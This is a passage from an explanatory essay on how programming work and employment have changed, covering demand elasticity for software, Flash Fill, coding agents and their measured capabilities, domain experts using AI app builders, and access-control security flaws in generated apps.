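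The occupational categories changed repeatedly. The census had three IT occupations in 1970 and twelve by 2010, and in the 2000 census two of the old ones split into eight. To compare the number of computer network architects in 2000 and 2010, Beckhusen had to take 26 per cent of one old occupation and 2 per cent of another. The household survey adopted new categories in January 2003, which caused "a complete break in comparability", according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Historical CPS employment for 1983‐99*. *How many programmers are there?*, on The Computer Boys, the website of Ensmenger's book, doubts that the official figures are accurate, partly because many people who programmed did not think of themselves mainly as programmers.

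### Computer programmers and software developers

Official definitions now separate two jobs that most people would call programming. Computer programmers write, change and test code from specifications that software developers or others have written. Software developers find out what users need, design the software and build it. The two jobs overlap in practice, but an accountant who wanted a new system would normally talk to a developer.

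Employers reported 530,730 computer programmers in the *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, but only about 130,000 in the same survey for 2022. Household surveys, in which people describe their own jobs, show a slower decline, possibly because some people whose employers class them as developers still call themselves programmers. Beckhusen's figures imply about 440,000 programmers in 2014, when there were already 1.1 million developers. Figures in Bessen's *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026) imply about 2.1 million developers by late 2022.

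Some of the lost programmers had only been reclassified as developers. The Computer Boys page attributes the fall after 2000 to this, but it can't be the whole explanation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* tables show that the number of full-time programmers fell by 18 per cent, from 689,000 in 2000 to 568,000 in 2002, before the new categories came in. The Bureau also reports that full-time employment in all computer and mathematical occupations fell by 9 per cent over those two years, which followed the collapse of the dot-com boom. By 2006 the wider group had almost recovered, while programmers were still 22 per cent below their peak. American companies were also sending programming work abroad, which is easier to do when the specification is already written.

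Better tools probably contributed too, since compilers, libraries and code generators most simplify the job of someone who only turns specifications into code. Coding clerks were in the same position in the 1950s. The work that grew was deciding what the software should do and designing it, which Brooks would have called essential.

### Cheaper software and the demand for programmers

If tools let each person produce more software, companies need fewer people to produce a given amount. But software also gets cheaper, so customers buy more. Whether the number of jobs rises or falls depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the amount bought rises when the price falls by one per cent.

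James Bessen, who directs a research group on technology and policy at Boston University, had set out the argument for industry in general in an earlier paper. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, starts from three relations, to which a constant elasticity adds a fourth:

1. Output equals output per worker times the number of workers, or q = A × L.
2. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of labour, so p = w/A, where w is the wage. If A doubles and the wage stays the same, the price halves.
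3. The number of workers is the amount customers buy divided by output per worker, or L = q/A.
4. If the elasticity is always e, the amount customers buy is proportional to A^e.

Employment therefore changes in proportion to A^e/A, which is A^(e−1). Jobs grow if e is greater than 1 and shrink if it is less. Suppose 100 developers write 100 programs a year at $100,000 each, and a new tool doubles what each developer can write:

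| Elasticity | New price | Programs sold | Developers needed | Change in jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | $50,000 | 141 | 71 | 29 per cent fewer |
| 1 | $50,000 | 200 | 100 | none |
| 1.5 | $50,000 | 283 | 141 | 41 per cent more |

The same productivity gain could eliminate 29 jobs or create 41, depending on the elasticity of demand. People who predict mass redundancies from a productivity figure alone implicitly assume that this elasticity is low.

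If domain experts take over a share s of the work that professionals would otherwise do, professional employment is multiplied by (1−s) × A^(e−1). With s at 30 per cent, A at 2 and e at 1.5, the result is 0.7 × 1.41, or 0.99, so the number of professionals would hardly change. With e at 0.5, the result is 0.49, so about half the jobs would disappear.

The share s counts only work that professionals would have done. When an accountant builds a budget spreadsheet that nobody would have paid a programmer to write, s does not change. Much of the "invisible" backlog of the 1980s was work like this. The majority claim, that domain experts write most of the world's programs, could therefore be true without many professionals losing their jobs.

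The formula leaves out a good deal:

- It assumes that competition passes savings on to customers. A company with few rivals might keep its prices up, in which case customers would have no reason to buy more, and doubling productivity would halve the jobs.
- It keeps the elasticity constant, however cheap software becomes.
- It treats labour as a single kind, although tools have affected computer programmers and software developers differently.
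- It holds pay constant. If a shortage pushes up developers' pay, prices fall by less than productivity rises.

The formula also fits programs written to order better than a word processor with millions of users, because selling one more copy of an existing program takes almost no labour. This problem disappears if "output" means new software and not copies.

The definition of output also affects A. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Successive AI tools, up to autonomous coding agents, led to a total increase of 180 per cent in the number of changes developers saved, but only 30 per cent in software releases. If e is 0.5, the larger figure implies 40 per cent fewer jobs and the smaller one 12 per cent fewer. Releases are the better measure here because customers cannot use unreleased code.

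### Boston University's figures for software

Bessen applies this reasoning to American software developers in a report that Boston University's Technology & Policy Research Initiative posted in April 2026. The report measures output as spending on software, adjusted for changes in price. For example, if spending rises 5 per cent while prices fall 4 per cent, real output rises about 9 per cent. Bessen found that real output grew about 9.3 per cent a year, while output per developer grew 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. Since output grew faster than output per developer, the number of developers had to rise.

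Bessen calls demand for software "elastic" but gives no number. The figures suggest an elasticity of roughly 2.1. At 9.3 per cent a year, output would have grown about sevenfold between 2003 and 2025. Output per developer rose to 2.5 times its starting level, so the number of developers must have grown about 2.8 times. If A is the factor by which output per developer grew and e is the elasticity, the number of developers grows by a factor of A^(e−1), which equals 2.8 when A is 2.5 and e is about 2.1.

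That estimate is based on the assumption that falling prices caused all the growth in demand, which is probably false. Between 2003 and 2025 Americans also became richer and bought smartphones, and companies moved their business onto the internet, so demand for software would have risen even if its price had not changed. But developers' pay rose, so prices may have fallen by less than the formula assumes, which would make the true elasticity higher.

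The data have other weaknesses. Software prices are hard to measure because the product keeps changing, and any error in the price index carries over into both output and productivity. The output figures probably leave out the spreadsheets and small apps that domain experts make for themselves, so they don't measure how much programming moved to users. Some of the growth in developers comes from programmers whose job title changed. But even if all of the roughly 400,000 programmer jobs lost between 2000 and 2022 had become developer jobs, they would account for only about a third of the increase in developers.

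Bessen calls the evidence for faster productivity growth since 2022 preliminary because it covers only three years. The report puts the number of developers at a record 2.5 million in February 2026, although Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, find that growth in coders' jobs slowed sharply after ChatGPT appeared. Bessen argues that tools raised developers' productivity for decades without reducing their numbers, so a further gain of 50 per cent should not reduce them either. This follows only if demand for software continues to respond to productivity gains as it has in the past.

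### Cotton workers

In other industries, employment eventually stopped growing as technology improved. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the industry needed more than three times as many workers. The industry kept growing well into the twentieth century. In 1958 the mills that wove broad fabrics from cotton and man-made fibres had more than 300,000 production workers, but by 2011 they had 16,000. Foreign competition took some of these jobs, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the earlier losses to technology and changing demand.

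Bessen estimated how the elasticity of demand had changed in three industries, and called the results "very rough":

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotton | 2.13 in 1810 | 0.02 in 1995 |
| Steel | 3.49 in 1860 | 0.16 in 1982 |
| Cars | 6.77 in 1910 | 0.15 in 2007 |

Doubling productivity in cotton would have more than doubled the number of jobs with the 1810 figure, but cut it almost in half with the 1995 figure.

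People value some uses of a product more than others. Someone will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but will buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. While cloth is expensive, many uses would become worthwhile if the price fell a little further, so each reduction adds many sales. Eventually most people have all the clothes and curtains they want, and a lower price makes little difference.

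Demand for software in the 1980s and 1990s looks like demand for cotton cloth early in its history. A company would pay almost any price for a payroll system, but a small report often had to wait for years. The holiday-request apps built with low-code tools suggest that many low-value needs were still unmet in the 2010s. Software may also run out of uses more slowly than cloth, because new devices such as the smartphone create new uses. But people also found new uses for cloth outside clothing, and demand for it still levelled off eventually.

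My rough estimate of 2.1 for software is close to Bessen's figure for cotton in 1810, probably by coincidence. Cotton jobs grew for more than a century after 1810, but the formula doesn't predict how long software jobs will keep growing.

### What the growth until 2022 leaves open

The number of professional programmers in the United States had not fallen by 2022 if developers count as programmers, but the number of people with the title "computer programmer" had.

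The growth in jobs is much weaker evidence of whether domain experts were doing more of the programming. If productivity doubles and professional jobs rise by 41 per cent, the elasticity of demand could be 1.5, with users having taken over none of the work, or 2, with users having taken over 29 per cent of it. To tell these cases apart, one would have to know what users were building and whether professionals would otherwise have built it.

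The growth also does not prove that better programming tools created the jobs. Computers became far cheaper over the same period. According to Beckhusen, annual sales of personal computers rose from about 40,000 in 1976 to nearly 20 million in 1990. Every new machine needed software, so employment would probably have grown quickly even if programmers had kept using the tools of 1976. Better tools may have sped up this growth or slowed it, and the series does not show which.

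In the 2019 paper, Bessen limited the argument to the next ten or twenty years because markets might become saturated, as the cotton market did, and AI might come to do some jobs completely. So far, complete automation has been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared mainly because of automation. In the other cases machines took over some tasks and people kept the rest, so greater demand for the product still meant greater demand for workers. If software could be specified, written, checked and maintained without professionals, greater demand for it would not create programming jobs.

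## Systems that learn to write code, 2011 to 2026

Compilers, spreadsheets and low-code tools work out some of a program's steps, but the user still has to state every rule. In the 1970s Balzer tried to build a system that could supply rules the user had left out, but got no practical results. Microsoft succeeded with a much narrower task in 2013, when it added the Flash Fill feature to Excel.

### Flash Fill and the missing rule

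Researchers had been trying since the late 1960s to generate programs from complete logical descriptions of the result. The method could prove that a program matched its description, but *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025) explains that writing the description was often as hard as writing the code. A description of sorting, for example, must require that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would match the description.

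According to Gantenbein, in *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge*, Flash Fill began in December 2009, when a businesswoman on an aeroplane asked Sumit Gulwani, a Microsoft researcher, how to merge a column of first names with a column of last names. He did not know. On Excel help forums, he found that people with such problems rarely described a rule. They usually posted a few entries with the results they wanted, an expert replied with a program, and the user came back with a row where it failed. This exchange could take days. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, set out to replace the forum expert with software.

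The user types the result for one or two rows. The software then searches for programs that produce those results, written in a small language for cutting up and joining text, and runs the simplest one on the other rows.

Suppose the user wants surnames first and types "Rashid, R." next to Rick Rashid. The R could come from Rick or from Rashid:

| Full name | Surname, then initial of first name | Surname, then initial of surname |
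| --- | --- | --- |
| Rick Rashid | Rashid, R. | Rashid, R. |
| Bill Gates | Gates, B. | Gates, G. |
| Kathleen Fisher | Fisher, K. | Fisher, F. |

If the user types "Gates, B." in the second row, that rules out the second program. If the list also contains "Dr. Eran Yahav", a program that takes the initial from the first word will give "Yahav, D.", which the user also has to correct. The software can then switch to taking the initial from the first word that doesn't end in a full stop.

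People who type "Rashid, R." seldom notice that it is ambiguous. Gulwani's prototype therefore ran all the surviving programs on every row and highlighted the cells where they disagreed, so the user knew which rows to check. On more than 100 problems, mostly from the forums and the Excel team, it never needed more than four rounds of correction.

The method does not guarantee correct results for rows added later. One forum user wanted to extract codes such as 865-000-0030. If every code in the sheet begins with 865, a program that looks for those digits gives the same results as one that accepts any three characters. Gulwani saw no need to choose between them, which is reasonable for a list that someone cleans up once. But if a department runs the program every month, the version that looks for 865 will miss any new code that begins with 866.

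Flash Fill worked because its scope was narrow. Gulwani's prototype could not turn a date into a day of the week, because it could process letters, digits and punctuation but had no information about calendars. Rich and Waters had argued that a brief request works only if the recipient knows the subject.

### Software 2.0

In November 2017 Andrej Karpathy, then head of artificial intelligence at Tesla, published the essay *Software 2.0*. In Software 2.0, people collect examples of the behaviour they want and choose the general form of a neural network, instead of writing instructions. Training then adjusts the network's numbers until its outputs match the examples. Karpathy argued that for many real problems, collecting examples is much easier than writing the program.

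Hamming had noticed in the 1990s that a neural network could do a job in place of a program. Karpathy went further and predicted that most "2.0 programmers" would collect, clean and label data, while a smaller number of conventional programmers maintained the software for training.

Domain experts are well suited to choosing and labeling the examples. A dermatologist could mark thousands of photographs of moles as harmless or suspicious without explaining how she decides. Experts had found such explanations hard to give when knowledge engineers interviewed them to build expert systems.

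Choosing the examples takes as much care as labelling them. If doctors usually put a ruler beside a mole only when it worries them, the network may learn to look for rulers. It would then do well on photographs from the same clinic and badly elsewhere. The dermatologist could find this problem by looking through the photographs, but not by reading the network, which contains only millions of numbers.

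Payroll is a poor fit for this approach. A network trained on old payslips might get most payslips nearly right, but workers expect exact pay. If the company changed its holiday rule, somebody would have to calculate payslips under the new rule before the network could learn it, whereas the same change to an ordinary program might take one line.

### How a language model writes a program

Developers train a language model from examples, as Karpathy described, but the model can produce an ordinary program. The model works with tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, a number or a bracket. At each step it calculates how likely every possible token is to come next, given the request and everything written so far. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats.

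For the request "Pay time and a half over 40 hours", a model might write this in the language Python:

```
def weekly_pay(hours, rate):
    overtime = max(hours - 40, 0)
    return hours * rate + overtime * rate * 0.5
```

For 46 hours at $20 an hour, the code gives the correct $980. The 40 comes from the request, but much of the rest of the code does not. The code takes one number for the hours, so somebody has already decided whether that number includes holiday hours. It also takes one rate, so it cannot handle a worker who does two jobs at different rates.

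The model fills such gaps with whatever is common in the programs and documents it learned from. This usually helps, but it leads to mistakes when a company's rules are unusual.

Flash Fill's prototype could highlight ambiguous cells because it kept every program that fitted the examples. A language model normally produces one program, and nothing in the code marks which details came from the user. A user can ask the model to list its assumptions, or generate the program several times and compare the results on real data.

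Developers also train models by reinforcement learning. They give a model programming tasks, run the programs it writes, and adjust it to make successful programs more likely. This works well for programming because a computer can check the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

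### What a coding agent can check

A coding agent puts the model in a loop. The software around the model lets it open files and run commands, and passes the results back to it as more text. With the payroll, the loop might go like this:

1. The agent reads the request and the file of hours, and writes a program.
2. It runs the program, which stops with an error because a clerk typed "38.5h" in one row. The agent adds a line that removes the letter.
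3. It runs a test in which 46 hours at $20 should pay $980. The program gives $1,380 because it applied the higher rate to all 46 hours, so the agent corrects the formula.
4. It runs everything again, finds no errors and reports that it has finished.

The agent loop removes much of the work that used to stop beginners, such as deciphering error messages. A cryptic message like FORTRAN's "non-zero level reduction" would hardly slow an agent down.

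The agent still has no information about whether holiday hours count towards the 40, because the program runs without an error either way. If the agent writes its own test for a week with a holiday, the test will probably contain the same assumption as the code.

*Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (Sarkar, 2023) reprints a mistake made by an early model. The user had a table of American football championships and asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won. The model's code instead counted the games New Orleans had hosted. Running it would have produced a believable number and no error message.

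A payroll accountant can supply a better test than the agent can. The company has last year's hours and payslips, so the accountant can tell the agent to keep working until the program reproduces every payslip to the cent. Like Flash Fill, this method works from examples, but it uses thousands instead of two. To match the payslips, the program has to follow the holiday agreement even if nobody remembers to mention it. The accountant has to think of asking for this test, though, and it cannot cover situations that did not arise last year. The program will also reproduce any mistakes in the old payslips.

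### Two forecasts from 2023

Matt Welsh, a former Harvard professor of computer science who was running an AI start-up, published *The End of Programming* in *Communications of the ACM* in January 2023. He extended Karpathy's idea of Software 2.0 to nearly all software. He predicted that trained AI systems would replace most programs, and that an AI would write whatever simple ones people still needed. Engineers would spend their time on examples, training data and ways of evaluating the result.

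The second half of the forecast has proved more accurate than the first. Models now write a great deal of code, but it is mostly ordinary software, and companies have not replaced their payroll systems with neural networks. An ordinary program gives the same answer every time, costs very little to run, and can be inspected and tested. Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that spreadsheet users who see the function SUM know the total is right because Microsoft wrote and checked that function, while a model's own explanation of a result can be wrong.

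Sarkar's essay was about people who program for themselves. Its "generative shift hypothesis" predicted that such people would:

- automate more of the work they already did with formulas and scripts
- start programming in places where they had not done so before, for example to move data between applications
- do it more often, because trying would cost them so little

Sarkar assumed this would happen and gathered no evidence for it. In the essay, Sarkar asked whether people who program for themselves would still need code, and gave eight reasons why they might.

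The first reason, that models often got the code wrong, has become much weaker since 2023. Sarkar expected this, but also expected people to respond by asking for harder things, much as a wider road fills with traffic. The elastic demand in Bessen's figures for software is the same effect. Another reason, which has little to do with how good the models are, is that people who have never programmed may not realise a job could be automated, so they never ask. Sarkar thought models might eventually suggest automating such jobs.

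Sarkar also suggested that the informality might be an illusion, because people still needed skill to write a request that worked. This was close to Parnas's view that each new kind of automatic programming was programming in a higher-level language. Sarkar was less sure that this would remain true, and thought careful requests might come to resemble legal or scientific writing, which people make precise when they need to.

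Some evidence also suggests that people do not always want to describe changes in words. Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, asked 18 people who worked with geographical data, two thirds of them professional data journalists, to program interactive maps. When participants could either type requests to a model or use menus and buttons, they made only 6.14 per cent of their edits by typing. The menus showed them what they could change, whereas to type a request they had to think of the change and describe it. They typed mainly to repeat an edit many times, or when they could not find the right button. The study was small and used GPT-5, an older model, but users of a better model would still have to describe the change.

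If the generative shift is happening, it will be hard to measure. Sarkar pointed out that Scaffidi's method, which relied on counts of spreadsheet and database users, stops working once people can program from almost any application.

### Measuring coding agents

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives a model tasks that human professionals have also done. The model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years, a more than thousandfold increase.

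Progress then went faster than forecasters expected. Willison (2026) described November 2025 as the point when "a whole bunch of much harder coding problems open up". In January, when the best model had a horizon of about 5 hours, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test it.

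The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

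OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents finished, without help, 46 per cent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated over those months, so part of the improvement may come from better choices.

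Success rates varied widely between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the serving tasks as complex coding tasks. Much of the difference is probably because monitoring a training run mostly means noticing when something goes wrong, while serving code has to be fast and fit into a large existing system.

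Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures like these with the benchmarks. At a success rate of 80 per cent, time horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models in September, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which puts OpenAI's at about 12 minutes. The ratios are rough because Naam converted scores from another index into METR's scale, but conversion error is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Benchmark tasks usually come with everything the model needs and a result that a computer can check, and work inside a company often has neither.

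Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a looser standard. By its count, Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR evaluators with access to internal evidence measured progress on well-defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate. They judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

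eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of OpenAI's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention over the previous six months. OpenAI's researchers can usually see where an agent has gone wrong because they are experts in both programming and their field. A success rate of 46 per cent is therefore very useful to them, since they can keep the good results and repair or discard the others. An accountant who delegated ten such tasks at the same rate would get back four or five correct programs and would have to find out which ones they were.

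## What domain experts build with AI, and what goes wrong, 2023 to 2026

In 2024 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published an experiment on whether people could use AI to do technical work they had no training for. It gave 480 of its consultants data science tasks, with 90 minutes for each, and compared their scores with those of 44 BCG data scientists, who worked without AI. Half of the consultants had a training session and then used ChatGPT with GPT-4. The others used older resources such as programming forums.

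In one task, the consultants had to write code to clean and merge two sets of sales records and find the five biggest customers in a given month. Consultants with ChatGPT averaged 86 per cent of the data scientists' score, and those without it averaged 37 per cent. Among consultants who had never written code, the figures were 84 and 29 per cent.

Most consultants already knew how to clean data with no-code tools, so they could tell whether the result looked right. Another task was to build a model that used past football results to plan investments, and neither the consultants nor GPT-4 were good at this. People with ChatGPT were more likely to get it wrong than people without it. So the tool helped most when users could recognise a correct answer.

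Consultants who could already code a little did 10 to 20 percentage points better with ChatGPT than novices, even on a task that involved no coding. BCG's explanation was that learning to code teaches people to break a problem into parts they can check. Consultants who spent an hour and a half producing code with AI scored no better on a later coding test than those who had not done the coding task.

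BCG's consultants could pass a written brief on to the model. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) tested whether beginners could write the brief themselves. They gave eight problems each to 120 students at three American colleges who had finished one programming course, and the problems were at the level of that course. The students saw only example inputs and the correct outputs. They had to describe the program in English to Codex, an early OpenAI model, and software then tested the code it wrote.

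The students eventually solved 57 per cent of the problems, but only 24 per cent of their attempts worked. One student succeeded on the thirty-second try. Many felt that they had described the problem well and did not know what to change, and some found that sending the same description twice produced two different programs.

Outside an experiment, users have to test the code themselves. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 32 beginners a total of 160 tasks and found that they struggled to understand code from a language model and to judge whether it was correct.

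Some of this is already out of date. A current agent could probably solve most of Nguyen's problems from the examples alone, and it would run and correct its own code. But describing what one wants is still difficult when there are no examples to copy.

### Vibe coding

In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who had written *Software 2.0*, coined the term "vibe coding" for a new way of programming. He told a model what he wanted, ran the result, pasted in any error messages, and tried to "forget that the code even exists". He thought this was good enough for throwaway weekend projects. Karpathy is an expert programmer and could have read the code he chose to ignore.

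The term "vibe coding" soon came to mean several things. Some people use it for any programming with AI, while others insist that it means never reviewing the code (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026, *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*). The narrow meaning is more useful here because it describes what people without training have to do.

Professionals mostly work differently. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers supervise agents and do not simply trust the code. Start-ups are also a poor guide to domain experts. *Vibe Coding as a Reconfiguration of Intent Mediation in Software Development* (Meske, Hermanns and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by the investment firm Y Combinator that AI had written 95 per cent of the code at a quarter of the start-ups it funded in winter 2025. But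 one of the firm's partners said the founders were highly technical and could have built the products themselves.

Thorgeirsson and colleagues ran the most careful experiment on vibe coding in the narrow sense. They built an app builder modelled on a commercial one, with the code completely hidden, and had 100 students at universities in Zurich use it with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. The students had to copy a sample app, add a feature to another, and describe a third in detail. They also took tests of computer science, writing and general reasoning.

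The average student earned 45 per cent of the available marks. Students' marks correlated with their knowledge of computer science (0.39) and their writing skill (0.29). After the researchers allowed for general reasoning, the correlation with computer science fell to 0.28 but remained clear, while the correlation with writing fell to 0.19 and could have been chance.

Knowing computer science therefore helped people who could not see any code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues did not establish why, but students with more training may have been better at working out which details the model needed. The effect was moderate, and computer science and writing together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in marks. Every participant had taken an introductory computer science course, so the experiment did not include anyone without training.

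A short lesson in writing prompts may help a little. Tran, Marwan and Price (2026), in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, randomly assigned sessions of first-year engineering students to one of two 45-minute lessons. One taught them to tell a model a program's inputs and outputs, how to get from one to the other, and how to handle unusual cases. The other taught them to read code. The 55 students in the analysis solved just under half of the test problems beforehand. After the lessons, scores were higher by 10.8 percentage points in the prompting group and by 1.1 in the code-reading group. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.056), and the prompting group had also practised on problems like those in the test.

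Students' confidence rose much faster than their skill. On a scale of 0 to 100, confidence rose 35 points among those who had learned to write requests and 22 points among those whose scores barely changed. Panko had found the same overconfidence in people who had just finished a spreadsheet.

All of these participants were students working on somebody else's problem, so they lacked a domain expert's main advantage, which is knowing the problem. In *Bespoke Visual Assistance*, five blind and low-vision people who were comfortable with technology used a coding agent to build 37 phone-camera tools over two months, and changed them 68 times. One tool helped the user find the right Uber, which no commercial product did. The makers knew what they needed, but they sometimes could not confirm that a tool had described a scene correctly.

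*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes CLAX-PT, scientific software that a physicist produced by supervising a coding agent. The program passed its numerical tests, but the physicist noticed that one of its calculations was physically invalid. A professional programmer who did not know the physics would probably have accepted it.

Nobody seems to have published the obvious next experiment, which would give professional developers and accountants or nurses the same agent and the same accounting or nursing problem. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, found 144 sources that dealt with the kinds of people or tasks involved. Of these, 78 per cent presented vibe coding as being for novices or non-programmers, but the review could report no finding on how novices and experts differ.

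### Who uses coding agents

Companies that sell AI tools have much larger samples than any experiment, but those samples include only people who chose to use the tools. Companies that make app builders make the boldest claims. Thorgeirsson and colleagues quote Replit, which reports more than 40 million users and whose chief executive has claimed that 75 per cent of its users never write a line of code. Its competitor Lovable reports more than 10 million projects. These totals include people who tried the product once and projects that nobody finished.

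Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read the transcripts and judged whether each session had succeeded. It also guessed the user's occupation in about 70 per cent of sessions, from clues such as file names and legal documents. Software workers were the largest group, followed by people in business and finance, the arts and media, management, and science.

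"Verified" success means that Claude judged the session a success and also found firm evidence, such as a passed test or the user's explicit confirmation:

| Sessions | Verified success | At least partial success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software workers, when the session changed code | 34 per cent | 89 per cent |
| Other occupations, when the session changed code | 29 per cent | 88 per cent |
| Users whom Claude rated as novices at the task | 15 per cent | 77 per cent |
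| Users whom Claude rated as intermediate or better | 28 to 33 per cent | 91 to 92 per cent |

People's knowledge of the task mattered far more than their occupation, which made little difference. Anthropic defines expertise by the task, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which rules a program must follow and noticing the unusual case it gets wrong. Intermediate users did almost as well as experts, which suggests that a working knowledge of the subject is nearly enough.

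This is the best evidence so far that domain experts can do what Hamming expected, but it has serious weaknesses:

- The people in each occupation chose their own tasks. A lawyer who sorts contracts and a developer who changes a bank's payment system can both succeed, but the lawyer may have had the easier job.
- People outside software who use a coding agent are probably more technical than their colleagues. Many of them may be the local developers whom Nardi and Miller met in offices.
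- Claude rated expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to check, and one sign of success was a passed test. Someone who asks for a test can therefore raise both ratings at once.
- Anthropic cannot see whether anyone used the program afterwards, or whether it worked.

The Zurich experiment, in which knowledge of computer science mattered, doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's results. Everyone in Zurich worked on the same unfamiliar apps, so nobody could make up for a lack of computer science by knowing the subject, the way an accountant can at work.

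OpenAI has published similar data on its own coding agent, Codex, which shares its name with the much older model that Nguyen's students used. *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in June. About 20 per cent were "knowledge workers" rather than developers, which would be about a million people. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the number of non-developers using Codex through organisations had grown 189-fold since August 2025. That number was very small to begin with, because Codex started as a tool for programmers that ran only from a command line.

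These figures are a poor measure of how many domain experts write software. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program sorted users by what they had mostly asked for in the previous 30 days. A nurse who spent the month building a shift planner would therefore count as a developer, and an engineer who spent it writing memos would count as a knowledge worker. The users classed as non-developers mostly produced reports, spreadsheets and other documents. Some of those spreadsheets are programs, but the data do not separate them from the rest.

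Outside OpenAI, adoption was still uneven. In June 2026, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT and Codex users with personal accounts had used Codex in the past four weeks, compared with 17.3 per cent of those with business accounts. On business accounts, the average engineer got 26.8 per cent of their AI output from Codex, while the average legal worker got 1.9 per cent.

Adoption was much faster inside OpenAI. Staff in departments such as legal and recruiting hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April it produced about 20 per cent of their AI output, and within another month about 75 per cent. These employees had unlimited use, training sessions and colleagues who had built the tool. They had, in effect, an exceptionally good information centre of the kind IBM Canada opened in 1974.

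More people are clearly making more software, but it is less clear whether others depend on it. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites evidence that the number of new apps in online marketplaces has risen without a matching rise in total use. It also says that no study in this group measured whether customers cancelled subscriptions after building their own replacements.

### Why an app can work and still leak

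Security is the weakness researchers have measured most often. A common mistake, broken access control, lets people see or change data they have no right to. Suppose the office manager from the low-code example now describes the leave-approval app to an AI app builder in a paragraph of English. The app stores everyone's requests in one table, including the reasons for leave, which may be medical. When an employee signs in, the page fetches that employee's requests from the database and shows them. The manager tests it with two accounts, and each shows only its own requests.

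But as in some low-code tools, this protects only what appears on the screen. Unless the database has its own rule, it will send the whole table to anyone who changes the page's request. In one widely used kind of database, the rule looks like this:

```
ALTER TABLE requests ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_requests ON requests
  FOR SELECT USING (employee_id = auth.uid());
```

It lets people read only the rows labeled with their own identity. The page looks the same to the office manager with or without it, so ordinary testing would not show that it was missing. Managers who approve leave would need another rule to see their own staff's requests, and someone would have to decide whether they should see the medical reasons.

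In 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for Replit, and a colleague examined 1,645 apps built with Lovable. They found that 170 of them, about 10 per cent, let outsiders read users' data because the rules controlling access were missing or faulty. Replit competed with Lovable, but the method was simple enough for others to repeat.

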